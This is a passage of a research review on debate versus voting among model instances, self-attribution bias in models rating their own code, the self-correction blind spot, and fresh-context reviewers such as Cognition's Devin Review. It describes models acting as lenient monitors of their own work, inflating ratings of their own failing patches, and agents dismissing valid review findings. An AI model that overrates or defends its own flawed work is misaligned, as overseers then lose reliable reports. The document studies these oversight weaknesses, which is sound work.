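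In experiments with seven model instances and up to ten rounds, Hu, Tan and colleagues found that debate scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, and lower in six. On LLMBar, which tests how well models judge other models' responses, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 81.8% with debate and 77.8% with voting. On the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench, voting beat debate by 4.4 points with one model and 7.8 with another. Most of the differences were small compared with their standard errors. The vote was also a weak comparison because it used only seven answers, while a debate could use 70, though extra votes would not have helped on questions where most instances shared an error.

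How often arguments change an instance's position is also uncertain. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 opinion questions. Instructing members to disagree changed what they wrote far more than what they chose. Members strongly agreed with each other in at least 70.7% of replies when the instructions were friendly and in at most 19.3% when they were hostile, but their last choices matched their first in more than 92% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so keeping the same choice was not necessarily a mistake.

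### Comparisons at equal cost

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared a three-round debate among three instances with a vote over nine independent answers, so that both methods generated about the same amount of text. They tested 23 open models on arithmetic, word problems, and academic and commonsense questions. On average, a single instance scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because every instance had to read the others' responses.

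In these debates, 7.6% of instances changed from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Teams whose members all used the same model overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities. So debate can correct a shared error, at least when one member starts with a different answer or finds one after reading the others' answers. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. On these benchmarks, though, nine independent answers were about as accurate as the debates.

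The same team found a fault that may have affected other comparisons. Some models wrote so much during a debate that they had no room left in their context windows for a final answer, and the scoring program marked their empty replies wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers enlarged the windows and by 0.06 points afterward.

Even when everything fits in the context window, reading other instances' text takes up space that an instance could use for reasoning. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves that, when the window's size is fixed, voting is at least as accurate as debate unless the other instances' text raises the best accuracy a model can reach.

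Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 474 comparisons from eight studies. Each tested a system of communicating agents against either several sampled answers or a system given the same amount of some resource, such as reasoning tokens. The communicating agents did no better in 74% of the comparisons. The sample is probably biased against debate, since most of the studies began as sceptical audits. In his own experiment on MMLU-Pro, debate scored 56.7% using about 19,600 tokens per question, and a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% using about 14,000. The difference in scores could be due to chance.

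He also proves that if every instance receives the same evidence, exchanging messages can't add information about the answer. It may still help a model use that evidence better, as more thinking or more sampling can. He suggests that communication might do better than those alternatives when the instances hold different evidence, an outside check verifies their corrections, or their errors are less alike.

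Giving debaters different evidence did not help much in practice. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built a task in which shared facts favoured a wrong candidate, while the facts favouring the right one were divided among five instances. Debate chose correctly in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote that used about as many tokens. Both did worse than random guessing among the four candidates, which would have been right 25% of the time, and one instance given all the facts scored 92.5%. The debaters rarely shared all their facts. When an instance's four peers all named the wrong candidate, it abandoned that candidate only 4.4% of the time.

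Results also vary when the instances judge whether a document supports a claim. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), a panel of three instances of one model scored from 8.5 points above a single judge to 4.4 points below it, depending on the dataset. The panel and the judge used different model variants, so the gap can't be attributed to debate alone. The panel's second-round arguments added little that was new.

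### Calling a debate only when it is needed

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could use it only where it helps. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one instance of the model, the leader, first answers alone. A program then checks the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. If they suggest doubt, the program calls in other instances one at a time, starting with an adversarial critic, and the leader decides whether to revise.

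On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gemini-2.0-Flash had the following results.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single instance | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate on every problem | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Debate only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, the selective method beat voting by only 0.4 points on the same problems, so its clearest advantage is lower cost. It is less suited to fixation, because a fixated model may be confident and wrong. Across the two models, 14.5% of the most confident answers were wrong, and a program that calls a critic only when it detects doubt would accept these answers without review.

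Disagreement among sampled answers is another possible signal. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) compared a single answer, a vote of three and a debate, each limited to 960 generated tokens. They tested two models with about 8 billion parameters on 300 questions that each required several facts and on 150 mathematics problems. Debate did best in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset. On the mathematics problems, one of the models, Llama, scored 83.3% with voting and 60.7% with debate.

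On the 300 factual questions, always choosing the right method for each question would have raised accuracy by about 14 points over the best single method. The researchers tried to get some of that improvement by holding a debate only when all three sampled answers differed. This rule gained 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with the other model, Ministral, and either gain could be due to chance.

| Three sampled answers | Questions | Vote correct | Debate correct | Errors repaired | Right answers damaged |
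|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 52% | 51% | 17 | 18 |
| Two the same | 99 | 43% | 40% | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16% | 35% | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, debate turned few right votes wrong, mainly because only about 12 of those 74 votes were right before debate. When all three agreed, debate corrected 28% of the wrong answers and turned 27% of the right ones wrong, which is close to the neutral case in Choi and colleagues' model.

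Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi state that 66% of the debates that helped followed a unanimous wrong vote. In their counts for Llama, however, the share is 17 of 47, or 36%, and it reaches 66% only if two-to-one splits are included. Starting a debate only when the voters completely disagree would therefore miss about two thirds of the useful debates. Among those missed, the debates that followed a unanimous wrong vote are the closest match to fixation.

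The researchers also asked Llama to criticise each of the 127 unanimous answers and then decide whether to keep it. Llama changed its answer every time, whether or not a debate would have helped. The researchers had prompted it for a reason the answer might be wrong, which may itself have caused the changes.

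## The same work judged inside and outside the conversation that produced it

Experiments on debate change several things at once. A cleaner test changes only where the same work appears. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge the same code in the conversation that produced it and in a new one. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

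### Three places for the same patch

A chat model's context is divided into turns, some labelled as the user's and some as the model's. Khullar and colleagues used these labels to imply authorship. In their test of code correctness, a model wrote a patch, which is a set of changes to a program, to fix an issue from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The model rated the patch's correctness from 1 to 10 under three conditions:

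- Same turn: the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.
- Earlier turn: the patch appears in a previous turn of the model's, and the user then asks for a rating.
- New context: the patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation, without a named author.

The same-turn and earlier-turn conditions are self-review in the same context, and the new-context condition is a fresh-context review by the same model. The researchers ran the benchmark's own software tests to determine which patches were correct. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but wrong patches would be common.

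The researchers also varied where the patch came from. Sometimes the model judged a patch it had just produced. At other times they inserted another model's patch into the judge's own turn, as if the judge had written it. If the position of the patch or the wording of the request caused generous ratings, inserted patches should be rated just as generously.

### Ratings of correct and incorrect patches

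Khullar and colleagues evaluated the ratings using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

| Where the patch appears | Model's own patch | Inserted patch |
|---|---|---|
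| New context | 0.99 | |
| Earlier turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In a new context, the model ranked a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 in 100 pairs. The rate rose to 8 in 100 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and to 11 in 100 when it was in the same turn.

These drops can't come from a uniform rise in the ratings, because AUROC depends only on their order. Suppose two passing patches score 8 and 9 and two failing ones score 3 and 5. Adding a point to every score leaves the AUROC at 1. Adding 4 points to only the failing patches raises them to 7 and 9, and the AUROC falls to 0.625. A developer who accepts anything rated 8 or higher would then accept one of the failing patches.

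Khullar and colleagues found that ratings were inflated mainly for incorrect patches, the work that most needs criticism. Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since a rating near the top of the scale has little room to rise.

The paper is inconsistent about which models produced these figures. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but a caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the table's two columns differ in the judge as well as in the origin of the patch. The comparison within the "own patch" column is unaffected. The researchers also had models rate each other's patches, and the gap between the new-context and earlier-turn ratings was generally largest when a model judged its own work.

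This pattern makes the bias easy to miss. A developer might test a self-reviewing agent on a stored set of patches from another model, measure an AUROC of 0.99 and then deploy an agent that reaches only 0.89 on its own patches. One possible reason for the difference is that models can sometimes tell inserted text from their own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some frontier models can do this, though their success depends heavily on cues such as style and formatting.

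### Stated authorship and longer reasoning

In a related test, Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written a patch had little effect on its rating. In a new context, they showed models patches with security flaws and attributed each patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Each model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of 10 across these conditions. The ratings shifted much more when the patch appeared in the model's own earlier turn.

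However, stated authorship has mattered in other experiments. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice, supposedly from another model, and made a final choice. The prompt for the final choice either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

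The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it, although the answer was a single letter without reasoning and gave the model no new information. When the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared, and the rates of change were 33.2% when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

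*Who Flips?* (2026) reports a smaller effect of authorship on persuasion. Seven models read an argument against their answer, either unlabelled or labelled as their own earlier reasoning. The label increased how often they changed their answers by 7.1 percentage points on average, and by as little as 0.5 points for one model. So telling a model who wrote something can affect whether it keeps its answer, even though doing so hardly changed the code ratings. Kumaran and colleagues' result suggests that an agent might judge its work more freely if told that someone else wrote it, but Khullar and colleagues did not test this inside the original conversation.

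In tests by Khullar and colleagues, letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before rating the security of code did not consistently reduce the bias either. The bias did weaken in some cases, perhaps because the patch then looked less like something the model had just written.

### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct an error without being asked to review it. The same wrong answer is placed either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and the model then continues. In one example, the wrong answer is that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrects this to 2 when it appears in the user's message, but ends its response without a correction when the error is in its own turn.

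Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as 1 − P_own/P_user, where P_user is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in the user's message, and P_own is the share after the same error in its own turn. On grade-school mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4% when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own turn, a blind spot of about 33%.

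Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Of every 100 errors the models corrected in a user's message, they left roughly 64 uncorrected when the same errors appeared in their own output, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the gap.

Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer.

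| Test | Error in user's message | Error in own turn | Own turn plus "Wait" | Own turn plus "But" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 92.2% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% | 61.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% | 43.0% |

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Typical collections of example answers contain almost no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait", while collections written by reasoning models contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning collection reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own turn.

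Tsui also changed a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to make an error in its own turn look more like one in a user's message. On grade-school mathematics, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's message. This is good evidence that the turn label itself affects correction. Tsui does not extend his claim from the label to authorship, because his design changes the error's position in the conversation along with its label.

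The blind spot may arise more because models fail to look again than because they judge their own work leniently. When a model's own turn already contains a completed answer, the model can stop there, and adding "Wait" removes that option. Khullar and colleagues' models had to give a rating, so they could not stop. This difference could explain why Tsui found a large effect with inserted errors while Khullar and colleagues found almost none with inserted patches. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), which tested review in a new session using planted errors, cites the blind spot as a reason to expect a benefit but does not measure the blind spot directly.

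### Self-preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of people or other models when human annotators judge them equally good. Measuring this bias requires comparing different texts, whereas Khullar and colleagues and Tsui kept the text the same and changed where it appeared.

A new context doesn't change the text or the model's weights, so it may not reduce a model's preference for its own writing. Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, linked this bias to perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text. Models favoured low-perplexity text more than human judges did, whether or not the models had written it. A fresh instance of the same model would assign the same text just as high a probability.

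*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that self-preference is hard to measure, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) notes that when the judges and the models they judge come from the same pool, each judge assesses a different set of rivals, which makes the cause of any bias harder to identify.

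*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes a small check in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro estimated the chance that their own and each other's patches would succeed. Both favoured GPT's patches. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's patches also passed more often in the main experiment, so a difference in quality could explain both models' ratings without any self-preference.

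In the discussion of their online post, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, Khullar and colleagues reported that models rating code in a new context were hardly more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models'. A reader questioned how informative the ratings were, because almost every judge seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. That would be surprising for judges that separate correct from incorrect patches almost perfectly, unless GPT-5-nano's patches passed at least as often as GPT-5's.

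### Errors that remain in a new context

Moving work to a new context can remove the leniency a model shows toward work it has just produced. Neither Khullar and colleagues' design nor Tsui's main test shows whether reviewers in a new context catch errors that the model would make again from scratch. Testing this would require having fresh instances solve each problem, then checking whether reviewers miss the errors those instances repeat. Tsui also measures the blind spot relative to the errors a model can correct in a user's message, so the measure leaves out errors the model cannot correct either there or in its own output.

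How models handle artificial errors may also poorly predict how they handle natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct inserted errors, but the skill transferred poorly to errors the models made themselves. Even when a model detected its own error, it often repeated the original mistake.

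Tsui did run a separate test on natural errors, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. He collected wrong answers that the models had produced and left uncorrected, then presented them in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of the problems were very hard, but the rates were only 10.5% to 12.5% on one set after he removed its two hardest sources. Some of these corrections may not be due to the change of label, since a second attempt without the wrong answer might have succeeded too.

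Kaddour and colleagues' main experiment shows that a fresh context can achieve little on harder work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks typically require changes to several files. For each patch, a new instance of the model that wrote it received the task, the patch and read-only access to the code, but could not run tests. It then estimated the chance that the patch was correct. Other instances had to search for bugs before giving their estimates.

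| Model | Patches that passed | Average estimate, ordinary review | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The ordinary reviewers did barely better than guessing, although none had seen the history behind the patch. The AUROC of 0.99 in Khullar and colleagues' new-context condition therefore doesn't hold for every coding task. Their models wrote each patch in a single pass for an older benchmark, so the failures may have been easier to recognise.

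Searching for bugs made the reviewers less overconfident. The share of failing patches that they rated at least 70% likely to succeed fell from 72% to 45%. One of the failing patches added a field to a list of data to fetch. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, but the bug-searching reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the output, and lowered its estimate to 25%.

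For GPT, however, the bug search lowered the estimates for passing and failing patches by almost the same amount, so it made the model more cautious without helping it tell them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failing patches than for passing ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Instances that estimated the probability of success before any patch existed did slightly better than the ordinary reviewers, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. The differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch may anchor the reviewer, and a new context cannot prevent this because the reviewer still has to read the patch.

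## Review in a fresh session: a planted-error experiment and a production system

A reviewer in a new session avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it may still miss most of the errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work and counted how many a model found with and without the history behind the work. The study first appeared in March 2026, and Song withdrew much of what it claimed about the benefits of fresh sessions in a revised version.

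### Thirty artefacts and four ways to review them

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the artefacts in Korean: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model supplied five errors for each. These were a false fact, an internal contradiction, something that would fail in the intended setting, a passage that readers could misunderstand, and an important omission. One planted error made a function that counts business days exclude only Sundays, so it counted Saturdays as working days. Another, in a script about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, credited the protocol to OpenAI instead of Anthropic.

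The model then reviewed the artefacts under four conditions, which differed in what it could see:

- Same-session review: the artefact and the whole conversation that produced it.
- Second same-session review: the same material plus the first review.
- Fresh session with the prompt: the artefact and the request that led to it.
- Fresh session: the artefact alone.

Song ran every condition three times on every artefact, for 360 reviews in all. Song used a tool that starts each review with an empty context, but doesn't explain how the same-session reviewers received the earlier conversation.

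A program compared each finding with the planted errors, using its location, its wording and the type of error. Precision is the share of findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. A reviewer could reach perfect recall by flagging every line, or high precision by reporting a single obvious mistake. The F1 score combines the two measures:

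F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an artefact contains five planted errors and a reviewer makes four findings, two of which match planted errors. The reviewer's precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. When precision and recall differ, F1 is closer to the lower of the two. With a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, F1 is only 33%, although the ordinary average is 60%.

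The table gives the revised results, averaged over artefacts and runs.

| Condition | Findings per artefact | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 4.5 | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same-session review | 5.6 | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the prompt | 4.3 | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second same-session review | 5.5 | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A single same-session review found slightly more of the planted errors than the fresh-session review. The fresh-session review had the higher F1 because it reported fewer findings that matched no planted error, 3.1 per artefact compared with 4.2. Some of those unmatched findings may be real mistakes that weren't planted, rather than false alarms.

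### What the revision changed

In the first version, Song reported that the fresh session clearly beat all three alternatives and that the ranking was the same in every run. But Song had tested only the first run for statistical significance, and the fresh session ranked first only in that run.

| F1 score | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% |
| Same-session review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) |
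| Fresh session with the prompt | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% |
| Second same-session review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% |

The excluded run's records contain no raw model output, and 92% of its descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song left the run out because there was no way to confirm that the descriptions were the model's unedited words. It was the lowest of the three same-session runs, so excluding it raised that condition's average from 24.5% to 27.1%. The other runs also lack raw output, and the revision describes them as unverified.

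After the exclusion, only the advantage over a second same-session review was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.004. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the conditions were equivalent, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The p-value was 0.26 against a single same-session review and 0.057 against a fresh session that had the prompt.

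That last p-value would have been 0.043 with the excluded run left in, even though the data behind that comparison would have been the same. It changes because the correction for multiple comparisons adjusts each p-value according to the others. The evidence for a difference in this comparison was borderline either way.

Even the result that survived depends mostly on the first run. The fresh session scored 18.5 points higher than the second same-session review in run 1, 2.5 points higher in run 2, and 0.2 points lower in run 3. The fresh session's score varied by 13.5 points between runs, about twice the largest gap between any two conditions' average scores.

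The second review's low score could have other causes. The reviewer could see the first review and may have left out errors already listed there, which would lower the score even if the reviewer's judgement were no worse. Song did not track individual errors from one pass to the next, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

The conditions also differed in language, since the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, following the earlier conversation, and the fresh reviewers wrote in English. The model may reason better in English, which would favour the fresh sessions. But the matching program compared their English wording with Korean descriptions of the errors, which could have lowered their scores. It is not known which effect was larger.

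The comparison between the two fresh conditions is the cleanest in the study because both used the same language. But it tests only whether seeing the original request helps a reviewer, not whether a fresh context does.

### Three quarters of the errors missed

On average, the fresh reviewer found 1.4 of the 5 planted errors in an artefact, and its recall was 27.1%. Some of the misses are probably due to the matching program, which gave less credit to findings that were in the wrong place or used different words, but Song did not measure how many.

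The fresh reviewer caught 40% of the critical errors, 29% of the major ones and 18% of the minor ones. The same-session reviewer caught 32%, 32% and 22%. A fresh session may therefore be better for catching critical errors, but there was no significance test for this difference, and the fresh reviewer still missed most critical errors. It found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the errors about the intended setting.

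This matters for a developer who treats a clean review as permission to proceed. If each error had a 27% chance of detection, independently of the others, a reviewer would miss all five errors in an artefact about 21% of the time.

Further fresh reviews can help only if they find different errors. In an informal case, one new session found 15 errors in the paper's own draft, and a later session found ten problems with the references that the earlier one had missed. Seven of the 15 reference entries contained wrong or invented author names. However, Song had told the later session to check the references, so its different task may explain its success better than its clean context.

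The first version still contained serious errors after these reviews. It included the false statement about the ranking, and it credited Tsui's study of the self-correction blind spot with figures that do not appear in it. Song found these mistakes by going back to the records of each session and checking every citation against its source. Both checks used evidence from outside the draft.

A planted error also differs from a mistaken theory that an agent has worked out for itself. The payment agent's context contains its own arguments for blaming memory. The error about Saturdays was planted, so the conversation contained no argument for it and a same-session reviewer had little to defend.

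For this reason, the experiment can't measure how well a new session frees a model from its own theory. In that case, the benefit could be larger than it was here, because the new session would remove a misleading argument. It could also be smaller, if a fresh instance arrived at the same theory again.

### Devin Review

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses a fresh-context reviewer on real software. Devin submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that others can inspect before they become part of the main code. A separate agent, Devin Review, then looks for bugs. Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan described this setup in the post *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*, which Cognition (2026) announced on 22 April.

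According to ZenML's summary of the post in *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), Devin Review catches an average of two bugs in each pull request Devin writes. About 58% of these bugs, or a little more than one per pull request, are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security vulnerabilities.

The coding agent and the reviewer deliberately share no context beforehand. According to ZenML, Cognition has three reasons for this:

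- The reviewer has to work backwards from the code without a specification, so it may look closely at areas that the coding agent barely explored.
- It can question the user's own instructions. If the user asked for an insecure design, the coding agent may simply have followed the request.
- Its context is short. Models tend to make worse decisions as their contexts grow, an effect known as context rot, and a coding agent may have accumulated hours of commands, errors and abandoned approaches. The reviewer starts from the changed lines and reads whatever else it needs.

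The last reason is separate from fixation, because a long context could harm a review even if everything in it were true. *Cross-Context Review* has the same ambiguity, since it estimates that a review session uses about 5,000 tokens and a typical production session more than 50,000. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could give a fresh reviewer an equally long but unrelated history. If its reviews were as bad as those from the original conversation, length would be the likely cause.

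ZenML's account does not include a comparison with a reviewer that kept the coding agent's history, so the figures do not show how many of the two bugs Devin would have found by checking its work in the same context. The average also depends on how many bugs Devin writes, since a coding agent that made more errors would give the reviewer more to catch.

The account doesn't say how many false rejections the reviewer made or how many bugs it missed either, so readers can't calculate the reviewer's precision or recall. The review often runs several times on one pull request and finds new bugs each time. Either the earlier reviews missed them or Devin introduced them while fixing others.

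Cognition accepts that the two agents may share biases from training, but it assumes that the training is good. Counting the bugs caught cannot test this assumption, because the count leaves out bugs that both agents miss. Using a reviewer from a different model family would address shared biases more directly.

The reviewer still gets some background. According to Cognition's documentation, *Devin Review*, it reads instruction files stored with the code, where a team can record its conventions, common mistakes and security concerns. When a pull request is updated, the reviewer usually concentrates on what has changed since its last review and carries its earlier findings forward. Those findings could also anchor its later reviews.

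### Who decides what to do with a finding

Devin Review sends its findings back to the agent that wrote the code. ZenML reports that Devin then filters the findings based on the user's instructions. This is meant to prevent endless rounds of review, changes the user didn't want, and work outside the task.

When automatic fixing is on, the Devin session that opened the pull request usually receives the findings before they appear as comments. It can fix a problem, mark the finding as invalid or leave it for a person. Cognition does not post findings marked invalid as comments, but people can still see them in a separate list.

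This filter can reintroduce fixation. If Devin misunderstood the task, the same misunderstanding is in its context when it judges the objection. In *The Age of Async Agents*, a 2026 Latent Space interview, Yan explained that Cognition had tuned Devin to fix the issues raised in some comments and to reply to others that the reviewer is wrong. Such a reply may be correct, because Devin has information the reviewer lacks, but it may also result from Devin's fixation on its first idea.

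Customers can see how many findings Devin or a person fixed or dismissed. These figures roughly measure uptake, but not how often the dismissals were right. A team could estimate that by having people check a sample of the findings Devin marked as invalid.

### Cognition's case for shared histories

Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, published ten months before the 2026 post, advised most developers against building multi-agent systems. *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of that earlier post, lists two principles. The first is that agents should share their full histories, not just individual messages, because an agent that receives only a summary may misunderstand its task. The second is that every action contains implicit decisions, and agents that act separately may make conflicting ones.

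jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with Yan, compares the loss of information between agents to a game of telephone. Its example is a copy of the video game Flappy Bird. Suppose one agent builds the scenery and another builds the bird. Both have to choose a visual style and a speed, and if neither can see the other's choices, the parts may not fit together.

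Yan's two positions are compatible because Devin Review does not write the code, even though withholding the history from a reviewer seems to break the first principle. According to ZenML, Cognition now lets only one agent make changes, while the others contribute "intelligence rather than actions". If a reviewer misunderstands the task, the coding agent can ignore its mistaken comment, whereas two builders that misunderstand each other produce parts that don't fit. The agent that makes the final decision also keeps the full history.

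Cognition still shares histories when an agent needs advice. In another setup ZenML describes, a small, fast model can consult a larger one when it runs into difficulty, and Cognition found that sending the larger model the smaller one's full context works well. This is riskier if the smaller model is fixated, because the context it sends includes its mistaken theory.

Two of Cognition's instructions may reduce that risk. Cognition encourages the smaller model to ask broad questions, such as what it should do next, and the larger one to look beyond the question it was asked. If the smaller model has not opened an important file, the larger one should tell it to read the file and ask again, rather than guess at the contents. This adds new evidence to the investigation.

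The models had also improved between the two posts. The Latent Space interview describes newer models as more willing to disagree, and gives this as a reason to think that two agents with different information could work out which of them is right. When Cognition gave its advice in 2025, an agent was more likely to accept whatever another told it.

### The cost of withholding history

A history that contains a mistaken theory also contains information a reviewer needs. Suppose the payment agent proposes raising the memory limit, and a fresh reviewer receives only that change and the service's code.

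The reviewer may not know the intent. If nobody tells it that customers can't pay, it may approve the higher limit as a reasonable way to prevent memory alerts. It also may not know the constraints, and could recommend a restart that the company forbids during business hours. It doesn't know what the agent has already ruled out, so it may ask for a network test that the agent has already run without finding a fault.

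The reviewer's lack of history is useful when an instruction is itself the problem, as with the insecure design that a user requested. But it can also lead the reviewer to mistake a deliberate, harmless choice for a bug. Someone with the history then has to sort the findings, so Cognition sends them back to Devin, even though Devin may reject a valid one.

*Cross-Context Review* includes a small test of giving some of this information back by showing a fresh-session reviewer the original prompt. This did not help. F1 fell from 28.6% to 23.8%, the share of errors found fell for all five types, and the number of unmatched findings barely changed (3.2 per artefact with the prompt and 3.1 without). Song suggests that any material from the production session may anchor a reviewer, even a statement of what the user wanted.

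However, reviewers had little need of the request to find the planted errors. A reviewer can tell that code counting Saturdays as business days is wrong without reading the request. The reviewer needs the request to catch work that is sound in itself but does the wrong job, such as a program that correctly counts calendar days when the user asked for business days. A fairer test would include errors of this kind.

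Cognition brings the author's stated intent back into review when deciding whether to approve a pull request. Its documentation describes an experimental feature that can approve one without human review. Among other things, the feature checks whether the change matches that intent.

A team can usually give a reviewer the user's goal and constraints without revealing the agent's theory, as long as the request does not already name a cause. It is harder to share what the agent has ruled out without also sharing its theory. The payment agent might report that it has ruled out the database, having attributed the failed connections to an overloaded service. A reviewer that accepted this would reject the correct diagnosis. If the team instead reports that connections began to fail at 00:00, the reviewer can draw its own conclusion.

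The work itself may also carry the agent's reasoning into a fresh session. In the Latent Space interview, Yan said that Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write long comments above functions explaining why it chose an approach and rejected the alternatives. He also described GitAI, a tool that stores the prompts given to an agent alongside the code, so later agents and reviewers can look up the reasons for a decision. Such records help a reviewer distinguish a deliberate choice from a mistake, but they also expose the reviewer to the reasoning that a fresh context was supposed to remove.

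## Restarting the agent itself with an empty context

A reviewer in a fresh session doesn't change the agent's context, so a fixated agent can still reject a valid finding. A context reset clears that context and starts a new instance on the same task. Anthropic relied on resets in a system that builds whole applications over several hours, then dropped them when a newer model made them unnecessary.

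### Resets in Anthropic's coding system

A long coding job can fill a model's context. With compaction, the framework replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. With a reset, a new agent starts with only its instructions and a handoff file, in which the previous agent recorded the state of the work and the next steps. A reset removes more of the history than compaction does, but the new agent depends on what the handoff file contains.

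In Anthropic's earlier version of the system, one agent split a product description into tasks, and a coding agent built one feature at a time, with a context reset between sessions. The coding agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began to wrap up unfinished work as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic calls this "context anxiety". Resets solved the problem where compaction alone had not, but they added delay, used more tokens and made the framework more complicated.

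Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so the engineer who built the next version removed the resets and let the agents run in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets had become "dead weight".

Context anxiety is a different problem from fixation. It can make an agent stop early even when its plan is right, while a fixated agent may pursue a wrong plan until its budget runs out. The case shows that an empty context can remove a behaviour triggered by a full one, but it is only indirect evidence that a reset would free an agent from a wrong theory. For the same reason, dropping the resets doesn't show that Opus 4.5 was less prone to fixation.

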